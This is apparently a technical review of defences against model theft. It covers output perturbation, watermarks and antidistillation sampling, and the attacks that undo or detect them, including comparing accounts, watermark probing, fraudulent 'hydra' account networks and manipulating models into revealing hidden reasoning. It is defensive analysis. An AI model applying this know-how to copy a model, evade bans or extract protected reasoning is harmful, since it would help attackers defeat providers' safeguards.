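Adaptive Misinformation fails if the attacker's pictures resemble the service's ordinary ones. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, argue that this is increasingly likely, since large public datasets cover most tasks. Their defence replaces the target model with a new model d, trained to be accurate but hard to copy:

min over d, max over f_s: E[ L(f_t(x), d(x)) ] − λ · E[ L(f_s(x̃), d(x̃)) ]

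The target model is f_t, and f_s is a simulated copy that the defender trains as an opponent. L measures the disagreement between two models' answers, x is an ordinary training image, and x̃ is a cropped, flipped, distorted or recoloured one that stands in for an attacker's query. In each round, the defender first trains f_s to imitate d on the changed images, then adjusts d to agree with f_t on ordinary images and disagree with f_s on changed ones. The weight λ balances these two aims.

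MISLEADER trains three such models with different network designs and returns the average of their answers. Unlike EDM, it doesn't choose between models, so there is no choice for an attacker to discover, but the service has to run all three for every query.

Cheng and colleagues tested this defence on CIFAR-10 against attackers who generate their own images. With soft labels and 20 million queries, it cut the copy's accuracy from 87.36% to 40.70%. With hard labels and 8 million queries, it cut the copy's accuracy only from 84.67% to 71.04%. The service's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.91% to 95.46% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.71% to 78.15% on CIFAR-100. Averaging three networks usually improves accuracy, so an ordinary ensemble might have gained as much.

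Copies made by KnockoffNets reached 54.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the original model was defended by MISLEADER, compared with 68.50% for EDM and 85.39% without a defence. The EDM and undefended figures are identical to those in the original EDM paper, as are the corresponding figures for CIFAR-100 and MNIST. Cheng and colleagues probably took them from that paper, in which case the comparison is fair only if their own attack used the same settings.

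The defence was designed for attackers with plenty of ordinary inputs. Cheng and colleagues describe the KnockoffNets images as similar to the target's training data but don't name the dataset. If they used the same images as the EDM paper, their attacker sent pictures of clothing to the digit classifier and CIFAR-100 pictures to the CIFAR-10 classifier, neither of which is ordinary input for those models. An attacker with ordinary inputs should do better. A service that is right about 95% of the time on such inputs will label about 95% of an attacker's collection correctly, which is enough to train a good model. A defence that stays accurate for honest clients can't prevent this, and can only withhold or distort the probabilities that accompany the top class.

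Smoothness can also help the attacker. Cheng and colleagues prove that a copy's error on real inputs differs from its error on the attacker's generated inputs by at most 2ρL · W₁. L is a Lipschitz constant that holds for both the target and the copy, ρ is a similar constant for the measure of error, and W₁ is the distance between the real and generated inputs. Smoother models have a smaller L, which lowers this limit, so success on generated inputs must carry over more closely to real ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest that their ensemble hinders the attacker by increasing W₁, but a higher limit doesn't show that the actual difference grows.

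### Recovering the truth without a contradiction

Suppose a service squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. An answer of cat 0.90, dog 0.07, truck 0.03 becomes roughly cat 0.993, dog 0.006, truck 0.001. The same image always gets the same answer, and similar images get similar answers, so an attacker learns nothing extra by comparing them. But an attacker who knows the rule can still recover the original probabilities from each answer separately, by taking square roots and rescaling.

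D-DAE, the attack Jiang and colleagues used to test AMAO, automates this step. In *ModelGuard* (2024), Tang, Dai and colleagues implemented it as follows.

1. The attacker trains 20 small models on public data, so that their true answers are available.
2. The attacker applies the service's defence to those answers, which gives a million pairs of altered and true probabilities.
3. The attacker trains a small neural network to turn the altered probabilities into the true ones.
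4. The attacker passes the service's real answers through this network and trains the substitute model on the results.

The original attack also includes a component that guesses which defence is in use. Tang and colleagues left it out because they assumed the attacker already knows the defence. Neither version requires extra queries to the service, so a detector that looks for near-copies of queries would find none.

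D-DAE undid most of the effect of Prediction Poisoning on Caltech256, a dataset of 256 kinds of object. The defence had lowered the accuracy of a model copied with KnockoffNets from 83.00% to 66.20%, and D-DAE raised it to 80.16%.

### The best possible guess

Several true answers may lead to the same altered one, so an attacker can't always reverse a defence exactly. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is then the average of all the true answers that fit, weighted by how likely each one is:

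r*(ŷ) = E[ y | ŷ ]

where ŷ is the answer received and y is the true one. Statisticians call this the Bayes estimator. Tang and colleagues approximate it with a large table of possible true answers and the altered answers they would produce. The attacker looks up an altered answer and averages the true answers listed beside it.

Adaptive Misinformation seemed to offer no protection against this attack. Copies of the Caltech256 model reached 82.78%, almost the same as without a defence. On CUB200, a collection of 200 bird species, they reached 71.61%, slightly more than the 71.28% without one.

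This is surprising, because an answer that comes almost entirely from the misleading model should contain little trace of the true one. The way Tang and colleagues built the table may explain the result. To keep it to a manageable million entries, they generated 20 possible answers around each of the target model's 50,000 true answers. A real attacker doesn't have those true answers. For a class with a true probability of 0.9, the generated values would typically be within 0.007 of it on Caltech256 and within 0.03 on CIFAR-10. If a false answer is nearly unique, finding it in the table could also reveal which true answer belongs to which picture, although Tang and colleagues point out that the attacker isn't told this.

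D-DAE had no such help, and it did little to weaken Adaptive Misinformation. It raised the copy's accuracy from 76.22% to 77.38% on Caltech256 and lowered it on the other three datasets. The lookup results are therefore better read as a worst case than as a forecast of what attackers will achieve.

### Averaging hard labels over crops

The smoothing attack averages the answers to three crops or flips of each picture. It is the smooth retraining that Lukas and colleagues used against DAWN. The attacker needs no table or knowledge of the defence, and the attack also works on a service that never gives false answers.

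If the service returns only hard labels, and three versions of a picture get "cat", "cat" and "dog", the average is cat 0.67, dog 0.33. This recovers some of the confidence information that the service withheld. In Tang and colleagues' tests, averaging raised the accuracy of copies trained on hard labels from 55.54% to 61.19% on CIFAR-100 and from 83.51% to 86.16% on CIFAR-10. The attack uses the target model's natural uncertainty about different views of a picture, and a defender can't remove that uncertainty without changing the model.

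### ModelGuard: making many answers share one

ModelGuard has two versions, neither of which changes the top class. ModelGuard-W is designed for an attacker who trains directly on the altered probabilities, and it returns the probabilities that should mislead that attacker most. ModelGuard-S is designed for an attacker who tries to recover the true answers, so it replaces many different true answers with the same altered one.

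1. The target model computes the true probabilities.
2. The service goes through its stored answers with the same top class, from oldest to newest.
3. If no stored answer is within a distance ε of the true one, the service adds the true answer to the end of the list.
4. The service returns the first stored answer within ε.

The distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all the probabilities and can't exceed 2. The main tests use ε = 1. At that setting, the defence could change an answer of cat 0.90, dog 0.07 and truck 0.03 to cat 0.40, dog 0.35 and truck 0.25.

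The service returns the first suitable answer in its list instead of the nearest because the list grows. If it returned the nearest, a later addition could change the answer to the same image. Additions go at the end, so the first match never changes. All clients have to share the same list, or two accounts could get different answers to the same image.

To measure what the nearest-match rule would reveal, Tang and colleagues sent 50,000 queries twice. Between 393 and 2,443 answers changed, depending on the dataset. For those queries, averaging the two answers brought the attacker 31% to 46% closer to the truth, but too few answers changed to noticeably affect the copy's accuracy.

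ModelGuard-S is still not consistent for near-copies. The service stores a new answer only when no stored answer for the same class is within ε, so any two stored answers for a class are more than ε apart. If the true answers to two near-copies fall on either side of the ε limit around a stored answer, the near-copies can get the same top class with very different probabilities. The attacker would also learn that the true answers are almost exactly ε away from one of the stored answers. Tang and colleagues tested repeats of the same picture but not near-copies.

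Their theoretical guarantee concerns how precisely anyone can recover the true probabilities. For N answers with C classes, any recovery method has an expected squared error of at least

(NC / 2πe) · exp( 2h(Y | Ŷ) / NC )

where h(Y | Ŷ) is the conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain the true answers Y remain once the attacker has seen the altered answers Ŷ. Strictly, the formula should count only C − 1 classes, because the last probability follows from the others and adds no uncertainty. A limit on recovering probabilities is also not a limit on the copy's accuracy, since the attacker always receives the true top class.

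The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the best copy that any of their attacks produced:

| Target model trained on | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | ModelGuard-W | ModelGuard-S | Hard labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 83.00 | 82.78 | 80.83 | 75.17 | 75.81 |
| CUB200 | 71.28 | 71.61 | 67.69 | 55.56 | 53.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.96 | 65.59 | 62.54 | 59.74 | 61.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.86 | 87.13 | 85.63 | 85.36 | 86.16 |

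ModelGuard-W seems very effective against an attacker who doesn't adapt, but the lookup attack raised the copy's score on Caltech256 from 56.02% to 80.83%. ModelGuard-S held up much better, even though the table of near-true answers favoured the attacker. It protected the model about as well as returning hard labels would, while still giving clients some information about confidence.

Adaptive Misinformation lowered the service's accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points in these tests. ModelGuard-S did not lower accuracy, but it made the probabilities less useful to clients, for example for detecting unfamiliar inputs by their low confidence. Tang and colleagues measured how often a familiar picture got a higher confidence than an unfamiliar one. The rate stayed above 80% for ε up to 0.75, and in most cases above 70% for ε up to 1.5. With hard labels it is 50%, the same as chance.

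### QUEEN: reversing the lesson

QUEEN tries to make the copy learn the opposite of the truth. The defender trains a set of small models to imitate an unfinished copy. If ŷ is the true answer and ŷ′ is the average answer of a few of these models, the service aims to return

ỹ = 2ŷ′ − ŷ

In ordinary training, the error that drives learning is the copy's answer minus the label, or ŷ′ − ŷ. If the label is instead ỹ = 2ŷ′ − ŷ, the error becomes ŷ′ − ỹ = ŷ − ŷ′, which has the same size and the opposite sign. Suppose the true answer ŷ is cat 0.90, dog 0.07, truck 0.03, and the imitation copy's answer ŷ′ is cat 0.50, dog 0.30, truck 0.20. The service returns cat 0.10, dog 0.53, truck 0.37, which pushes the copy further from "cat". If the formula gives negative numbers, the service returns the valid probabilities that point most nearly in the same direction.

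QUEEN reverses answers only for images that resemble the typical members of a class, and only after earlier queries have covered enough of that class. For less typical images, it distorts the probabilities but keeps the top class. The answer to an image therefore depends on what clients have asked before. QUEEN also selects imitation models at random for each reversed answer, so an exact repeat can get different probabilities. Selecting the models with a keyed hash of the image could remove this randomness, but the dependence on earlier queries is part of the design.

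On CIFAR-10, an attacker who trained directly on QUEEN's answers got a copy with 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing. An attacker who kept only the top class from each answer got a copy with 81.17% accuracy. That is 2.6 points less than with hard labels from an undefended model, so most of the altered answers must have kept the correct top class. D-DAE reached 78.21% and the lookup attack 84.24%, compared with 87.42% for a copy of the undefended model.

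The service's own accuracy fell from 92.74% to 90.01%. *QUEEN* also reports that a thousand queries took 4.28 seconds to answer, compared with 1.28 seconds without a defence.

### Watermarks in a model's ordinary behaviour

A defender can also mark copies without separate decisions, by training the watermark into the target model. In Entangled Watermarks, a 2021 scheme by Jia and colleagues, the defender adds a trigger, such as a block of white pixels, to some training pictures and trains the model to assign them a chosen class. An extra training term makes the network represent these pictures much like ordinary ones, so a copy of the model's ordinary behaviour should include the watermark. The later MEA-Defender uses two ordinary pictures spliced together as its trigger.

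An attacker never sends the trigger, so the watermark has to reach the copy indirectly. Xu and colleagues explain that pictures that slightly resemble the trigger get a slightly higher probability for the chosen class, and the copy learns this tendency. The answers come from one ordinary network, so repeating a query always gives the same answer.

Xu and colleagues' own scheme, Neural Honeytrace, produces the same tendency without retraining. It computes a similarity s between 0 and 1 from the target model's last layer of features, then mixes in the scores of the chosen class:

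mixed scores = (1 − s²) · true scores + s² · scores typical of the chosen class

So far this is a smooth, fixed function, but with probability s³ the service replaces the whole answer with the chosen class. At s = 0.5, this happens one time in eight, so two identical queries would be treated differently about 22% of the time.

The table shows how often copies of a CIFAR-10 model gave the chosen class for trigger pictures. All the attackers used KnockoffNets images.

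| Watermark | Direct training | Smoothing attack | Hard labels | Lookup attack | D-DAE with the service's true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled Watermarks | 39.9% | 2.1% | 8.9% | 39.6% | 4.4% |
| MEA-Defender | 61.8% | 15.6% | 40.8% | 59.8% | 10.8% |
| Neural Honeytrace | 65.0% | 68.8% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 11.8% |

Smoothing nearly erased Entangled Watermarks and lowered the attacker's accuracy by only about one percentage point. The answers contained no contradictions for the attacker to find. Averaging over crops probably blurs the faint resemblance to the trigger but leaves the main subject clear.

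In the last column, the attacker trained D-DAE's recovery network on pairs of the service's true and altered answers. This removed most of each of the three watermarks, and copies of two of the services were still about 86% accurate. The copy of the Neural Honeytrace service was only 64.19% accurate, compared with 83.23% for direct training, so an attacker facing that defence had to choose between accuracy and removing the watermark.

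Xu and colleagues argue from information theory that trained-in watermarks must fail when the service returns only hard labels, because a hard label can carry no other information. Their results on CUB200 contradict this, since MEA-Defender's success rate rose from 69.4% with soft labels to 97.6% with hard ones.

A weak watermark also takes more queries to prove. In Xu and colleagues' formula, the number of test queries is inversely proportional to the square of the success rate. Neural Honeytrace's lowest success rate on CUB200 was 25.6%, for which the formula gives about 1,180 queries, although their table lists half that. Entangled Watermarks had a rate of 1.6%, for which the formula gives about 300,000. On the same dataset, the Neural Honeytrace service was 80.13% accurate, compared with about 82.5% for the two services with trained-in watermarks.

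### Whether altered answers are worth their cost

*QUEEN* describes the loss of accuracy for honest clients as acceptable. The figures are less persuasive beside the simplest alternative, which is to return hard labels and leave every top class correct. Here is the best copy, in per cent, from any attack in the paper:

| Target model trained on | No defence | Hard labels only | QUEEN | Service accuracy lost to QUEEN (points) |
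|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.42 | 85.24 | 84.24 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.74 | 61.43 | 58.37 | 1.9 |
| CUB200 | 80.79 | 76.51 | 70.19 | 1.7 |
| Caltech256 | 83.57 | 76.04 | 72.44 | 3.7 |

On CIFAR-10, honest clients lose 2.7 points of accuracy so that the attacker's copy loses one more point. The trade-off is much better on CUB200, where clients lose 1.7 points and the copy loses 6.3 more. Hard labels are a drawback for clients who need probabilities, but QUEEN distorts the probabilities too. Kariyappa and Qureshi concede that such defences, including their own, don't suit applications that rely on the model's confidence.

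Defenders can reply that many attackers won't adapt. *QUEEN* argues that the recovery attacks take a lot of computation because the attacker must train many extra models. Its own timings suggest otherwise, at least for small images, since training ten such models for the defence took 94 seconds on CIFAR-10. Keeping only the top class takes no extra computation. However, an attacker may not know which defence is in use, and the versions of D-DAE and the lookup attack in these tests assume that the attacker does.

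The number of classes matters more than the choice of method. If the top class stays correct, altering the probabilities can't harm the attacker's copy more than removing them would, unless the attacker trusts the altered ones. In Tang and colleagues' tests, removing them lowered the accuracy of a KnockoffNets copy by 3.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, about 10 on CIFAR-100 and Caltech256, and 22 on CUB200. They conclude that no defence that preserves the top class can effectively protect a model like the CIFAR-10 one, because with ten classes a copy trained on labels alone is nearly as accurate as one trained on the probabilities.

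To do more damage, the defender has to give false top classes, and any that reach honest clients reduce the service's accuracy. MISLEADER appears to avoid this trade-off, making copies much worse without any loss for honest clients. But Cheng and colleagues did not test it against D-DAE or the lookup attack, and they leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. Attackers who adapted to QUEEN raised the copy's accuracy from 10% to over 80%.

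## Language models: detecting watermarks and altered answers in text

A classifier normally gives the same answer every time it receives the same picture, but a language model's answers to the same prompt usually differ in wording, and sometimes in their conclusions. This is because the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random according to the probabilities it computes for every token in its vocabulary.

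Sending a language model the same input twice shows very little, although it is the cleanest test against a classifier. If a model solves a maths problem 80% of the time, one run will be right and the other wrong in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs, even without a defence. The attacker therefore has to compare distributions of answers instead of single pairs.

Suppose an attacker suspects that one account gets worse answers than another and puts n checkable questions to each. If the accounts are right with probabilities p and q, the attacker needs roughly

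n ≈ 7.85 · [ p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) ] / (p − q)²

The factor 7.85 allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. If the unaltered account is right 80% of the time, the formula gives:

| Accuracy on the suspect account | Questions needed on each account |
|---|---|
| 79% | 25,600 |
| 75% | 1,100 |
| 70% | 290 |
| 60% | 80 |

A provider can hide a small loss of quality among the ordinary variation, but not a large one.

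Some services let clients set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so repeated answers mostly agree. An attacker who can set the temperature to zero is in nearly the same position as someone probing a classifier.

### How a secret key biases word choice

A watermark in generated text is a statistical bias in word choice that the holder of a secret key can detect. Providers want watermarks mainly so they can show that a text came from their model. A copy of the model trained on that text can pick up the bias, so a watermark can also help identify copies.

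One common design works as follows.

1. Before each word, the service combines the secret key with the word or words just before it.
2. The result splits the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, often of equal size.
3. The service makes the green words more likely and draws the next word.

In symbols, the new probability of a word w is

p′(w) = p(w) · e^(δ·g(w)) / Σ p(v) · e^(δ·g(v)), summed over all words v

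where p(w) is the model's own probability, g(w) is 1 for a green word and 0 for a red one, and δ sets the strength of the bias. With δ = 2, the odds of a green word against a red one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If two words were equally likely and only one is green, the service now picks that one 88% of the time.

The key holder recreates the lists and counts the green words. In a 200-word text from another source, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of about 7. If 140 are green, the count is 5.7 standard deviations above the expected 100, which would happen by chance less than once in 100 million texts.

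### When the bias is too regular

A reader without the key can't check a text in this way, and designers have often assumed that users can't detect the watermark at all. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) checks that assumption by developing statistical tests for the three most popular families of watermark. The tests use only a limited number of ordinary queries, and they also estimate the watermark's settings. They worked on a range of schemes and open models, and the researchers showed that running them on commercial services is feasible. The researchers conclude that current watermarks are easier to detect than people had believed.

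In a simple test of this kind, the attacker asks the model to write "seven" and then pick "apples" or "pears" at random, repeats this 100 times, and does the same with "eight", "nine" and so on. Without a watermark, the number should make little difference to the choice of fruit. With the green-list watermark, each number produces new lists. For about half the numbers, one fruit is green and the other red, and the split between them moves from 50–50 to 88–12. With 100 answers, chance typically moves it by only 5 percentage points. Testing twenty numbers takes 2,000 very short answers, and about ten of the numbers should show the bias.

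A model might produce "pears" unusually often after "eight" even without a watermark. The attacker can test for this by changing the rest of the prompt. The watermark's lists depend on the key and the preceding word, so a bias caused by the watermark will reappear in the new prompt, while the model's own bias is less likely to.

*Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2024) bases its method, Water-Probe, on this regularity. A watermark biases the answers in a consistent way as long as the key stays the same. Switching between two keys should therefore change the answers to different prompts in similar ways. Outsiders can't choose the secret key, but in a scheme like the one above, changing the preceding word has the same effect as switching keys.

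The table gives an invented example with four fruits, where the watermark triples the odds of green words. After "seven", apple and pear are green, and after "eight", apple and plum are. Without a watermark, the first prompt would give all four fruits equal chances, and the second would give 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%.

| | Apple | Pear | Plum | Fig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt, after "seven" | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
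| First prompt, after "eight" | 37.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Second prompt, after "seven" | 50.0% | 37.5% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Second prompt, after "eight" | 54.5% | 13.6% | 27.3% | 4.5% |

The prompts have different natural answers, but in both, changing "seven" to "eight" moves about a fifth to a quarter of the probability from pear to plum. The two lists of probability changes have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If the word made no difference, both lists would contain only sampling noise, and their similarity would average about zero.

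Liu and colleagues report that Water-Probe easily identified almost all mainstream watermarks and very rarely raised a false alarm on a model without one.

### Watermarks that leave the probabilities alone

Gloaguen and colleagues note that several newer watermarking schemes preserve the model's distribution, which seems to imply that nobody can detect them. Such a scheme uses the key and the preceding words to produce the random numbers that pick the next word, without favouring any list of words. Averaged over all possible keys, every word keeps its natural probability.

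But a service that always uses one key doesn't average over keys, so the same prompt leads to the same random numbers and the same answer. If an attacker asks for a coin toss 20 times and always gets "heads", this reveals the watermark, because 20 fair tosses would all match only once in about 524,000 tries. Answering exact repeats identically, which is the least a defender must do for a classifier, therefore exposes the defence in a watermarked language model.

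Designers can restore some variety in two ways, and both leave traces. In one, the service starts each answer at a random place in a long fixed list of random numbers. With 256 starting places, a prompt can have at most 256 different answers. If the attacker repeatedly asks for a long string of random letters, an unmarked model should almost never give the same string twice, but this service will probably do so within about 20 answers and almost certainly within 50.

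The other method is for the service to remember which word sequences it has already marked and to draw normally when one recurs. Only the first answer to a prompt then follows the key. AMAO had a similar problem, because its answer to a picture could depend on which near-copy arrived first. If each account has its own memory, an attacker can ask for a coin toss twice from each of ten new accounts. The first answers will all agree, which would happen by chance once in 512 attempts, and the second answers will vary. A memory shared by all accounts prevents this comparison, but only until the service clears the memory.

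### Changing the key, and what it costs

A defended model's answers should vary as much as the undefended model's, which for text means adding randomness. Liu and colleagues therefore propose choosing the watermark key more randomly.

Suppose the service picks one of K keys at random for each answer. After "seven", some keys favour apples and others favour pears, so most of the bias cancels across the attacker's sample. The typical remaining bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, and the number of answers needed to detect it grows in proportion to K. With 100 keys, the fruit test would take about 200,000 answers instead of 2,000.

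An attacker who knows about this could ask for many choices in one answer, since they all share a key. These choices would then match one another more often than choices from different answers do. This evidence is harder to interpret, because a model may repeat or avoid its earlier choices for reasons unrelated to the key.

The service could stop that attack by choosing a new key for every word, but this makes the owner's check harder. If a text under one key has 70% green words, a text under ten mixed keys has only about 52% when the owner checks it against any one of them. Even if the owner combines the results for all ten keys, reaching the same confidence takes about 2,000 words instead of 200. The check is much easier if each answer uses only one key. With 100 keys to choose from, the owner must run 100 checks and set a stricter limit for each, but needs only about 40% more text to keep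 false alarms at one in a million.

When a watermark is meant to mark copies of a model, it is harder to hide from an attacker without weakening it. A copy trained on the answers learns roughly the same average that the attacker measures. If mixing 100 keys hides nine-tenths of the bias from the attacker, the copy will also learn a mark about a tenth as strong as it would from a single key.

The defender could pair each key with an opposite that swaps the green and red lists. The biases then cancel exactly only if the two words are equally likely, in which case 88% and 12% average 50%. If the model would naturally pick "apples" 80% of the time and "pears" 20%, one key raises the share of apples to 97% and its opposite lowers it to 35%, for an average of 66%. After a number that puts both fruits on the same list, the share stays at 80%, so an attacker could look for the difference between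 the two shares.

### Copying through thousands of accounts

A company that wants to copy a language model cares less about finding a watermark than about whether the answers are good enough to train on. Copying a model by training on its answers is usually called distillation, although the word also covers the legitimate practice of training a small model on the answers of one's own larger model.

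In the campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. All three laboratories wanted Claude's most distinctive abilities, such as coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

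These campaigns also produce many similar queries, but from templates instead of seed images. In one example from Anthropic, a prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. The prompt looks harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. The repetition helps Anthropic recognise a campaign, but it also gives the attacker large sets of comparable answers without extra queries.

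The laboratories reached Claude through resellers that run what Anthropic calls "hydra clusters", networks of fraudulent accounts in which a new account replaces each banned one. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. If the provider alters answers only for the accounts it suspects, the operator can look for accounts that get worse answers than the rest.

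Testing each of 20,000 accounts with 80 separate questions would take 1.6 million queries, but the operator may not need a separate test. When most accounts are clean, their pooled answers provide the standard for comparison, which roughly halves the number of questions needed on each account. The average of just under 700 exchanges per account would then be enough to notice a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%, provided that the operator can check the answers automatically. At a 5% risk of false alarm, the operator would also drop about 1,000 clean accounts, a small loss if the operator can replace them.

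Altering an account's answers could also harm the reseller's other customers. These customers are breaking Anthropic's rules on access, perhaps without knowing it, but they aren't copying anything.

Anthropic lists four countermeasures. It trains classifiers to recognise attempts to copy Claude, including attempts to make it write out its reasoning, and builds tools to detect accounts that act together. It shares technical signs of copying with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. It applies stricter checks to people opening educational, security-research and start-up accounts, which copiers exploited most often. It is also developing safeguards to make Claude's answers less useful for copying without making the service worse for legitimate customers.

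DeepSeek used some of its queries to make Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and the grades could serve as rewards for training another model. A grade is more like a classifier's answer than an essay is. An attacker can submit the same work several times, or with trivial changes, and average the grades, so a defender's alteration would survive the averaging only if it always pushed the grade in the same direction.

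### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani and colleagues, 2025) changes how a model draws its words so that its reasoning remains useful to read but is poor training material for a copy. The service should choose words that are likely under the target model but will also harm a model trained on them, and these two goals compete.

The defender can't know the attacker's model and uses a smaller one, called a proxy student, in its place. For each possible next word w, the service computes

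score(w) = log p(w) / τ + λ · Δ(w), with Δ(w) = [ log q(w; θ + ε∇ℓ(θ)) − log q(w; θ) ] / ε

Here p(w) is the target model's probability for w, τ is the temperature, and q is the probability from the proxy, whose weights are θ. The function ℓ measures the proxy's error on some task, such as solving maths problems, and ε is a small number. The service turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a word.

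The term Δ(w) estimates how much training on w would harm a copy. The gradient ∇ℓ(θ) points in the direction that makes the proxy worse at the task. If shifting the proxy's weights in that direction makes w more likely, then training the proxy on w will tend to shift its weights in the same direction. The defender can compute the gradient in advance, so each word requires only two runs of the proxy, one with the original weights and one with the shifted weights.

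The number λ sets the strength, and λ = 0 gives ordinary sampling. Suppose the next word is "so" with probability 0.6 or "but" with probability 0.4, their harm scores are 0 and 5 respectively, and λ = 0.1. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "but" rises from 0.4 to 0.52. Either word may be a sensible continuation, and a reader would not notice the change.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) roughly measures the trade-off on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It tests strengths up to λ = 0.107, at which the target model still answers at least 70% of the problems correctly. In this range, lowering the target's accuracy by 20% lowered the copy's by about 40%. Raising the temperature, which makes the answers more random, lowered the copy's accuracy much less for the same loss in the target's accuracy.

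That loss of accuracy does a lot of harm to honest clients if everyone gets the altered answers. If only suspected accounts get them, an attacker can easily find the difference by comparing accounts. Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% takes about 80 questions on each account. If the 20% is a proportion of the original accuracy, the fall is only to 64%, and detecting it takes about 120 questions on each account. Maths problems suit this test well because a program can check the answers.

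An attacker who also has a clean account can detect the alteration by comparing how often particular words follow a given passage on the two accounts. This works because the same text always produces the same bias, as long as the provider keeps the same proxy and settings. At a temperature of 1, the method multiplies each word's probability by e^(λΔ(w)) and rescales, which is the green-list formula with a graded harm score in place of the lists.

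But detecting the bias doesn't remove it. A majority vote over several runs may recover the right final answer, but the attacker also wants the reasoning, and every run draws its words from the same altered distribution. Keeping only the runs that end in a correct answer discards the most damaged ones, but the rest may still contain harmful word choices. This gives defenders an advantage with text that they don't have with a classifier's labels, where outvoting a false answer gives the attacker the true one.

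The attacker can instead repair the copy after training it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries problems and receives a reward for correct solutions, so it can unlearn bad habits without seeing any more of the service's answers. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this training easily defeats defenses against copying. Its experiments with antidistillation sampling use small models from the Qwen family. The target has 1.5 billion weights, the copy 0.5 billion and the proxy 3 billion. The experiments alter the target's reasoning at three strengths, λ = 0.0316, 0.05 and 0.18.

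The strongest setting is well above the 0.107 limit in the GSM8K comparison, although the same λ may affect different models differently. The result matters most for tasks such as maths and programming, where a computer can check the solution, because reinforcement learning is harder to use when nobody can score the answers reliably. DeepSeek's use of Claude as a grader suggests one way round that difficulty. Using a model this way would make its grades worth protecting as well as its reasoning.

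### Altering answers without telling the client

According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the three US agencies that advise providers to alter their answers to suspected copiers suggest reducing the depth of the reasoning, giving a different but correct line of reasoning, or varying the style. The agencies want providers to hide these changes from suspected copiers but tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about them.

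Some of the three changes would be easier to detect than others. Shallower reasoning probably means shorter answers, and length is easy to measure. If the lengths of answers typically vary by half their average, about 100 answers from each account would reveal a 20% cut. A different line of correct reasoning wouldn't affect a test of accuracy, but it would give the copier correct material to learn from. It hinders the copier more if the provider picks reasoning that is hard to imitate, as antidistillation sampling tries to do. Changes of style might show up in word counts, though an attacker would have to tell them apart from an ordinary update to the model.

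The provider could avoid some of these contradictions by altering answers for whole groups of accounts that seem to belong together. This only works if the provider finds nearly all of the group, since one account that still gets unaltered answers is enough for a comparison. Copiers spread their requests over many routes, so the NSA, CISA and FBI also ask providers, cloud companies and resellers to combine their records. SecureWorld points out that competing laboratories have no established way to share such information, and that the agencies don't say who should organise it or how the law would protect those taking part.

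The main objection is that honest clients may get altered answers too. A company that sends many similar queries for its own business can look like a copier, and so can someone comparing models on a benchmark. SecureWorld argues that now the practice is public, heavy users may reasonably wonder whether their own answers have been secretly downgraded. They would have trouble finding out, because hiding an alteration better from copiers also hides it better from wrongly flagged clients, and few of those clients will buy a second account and run hundreds of test questions on both.

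Anthropic had already faced this objection. In June 2026, three months before the agencies published their advice, the company withdrew a policy that had quietly restricted researchers who used its model Claude Fable 5 to build competing AI models (Dent, 2026, *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*). The restriction applied to a type of use, and some of the people it affected were the kind of researchers the agencies later wanted providers to inform.

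### Withholding the reasoning

Providers can also withhold the most valuable part of an answer. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply, and the provider can hide it and show only the reply or a summary. Like returning only hard labels from a classifier, this gives the attacker less to learn from. It also leaves less text in which the attacker could find contradictions.

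Copiers have responded by trying to extract the hidden text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an operation that began by early July. The operators manipulated their conversations with the models until the models reproduced the protected reasoning, without breaking any encryption or entering a database.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes layered protections for single requests and measures against whole campaigns. O'Shei (2026) summarises the details in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Classifiers look for leaked reasoning in the instructions that a model sends to other software. If a client edits an earlier message in a conversation, the service deletes the reasoning that followed it, so an attacker can't return to the same hidden reasoning with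 slightly different wording around it.

On OpenAI's internal test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. Even the lower rate could matter at the scale of these campaigns. If real attempts succeeded as often as those in the test, a million of them would yield about 2,000 pieces of reasoning, compared with 540,000 at the earlier rate.

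Anthropic has taken a similar approach, and its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data copiers collected by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the drop to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. These figures can only include copying that Anthropic detects, so they would overstate the drop if some copiers had moved to methods it doesn't recognise.

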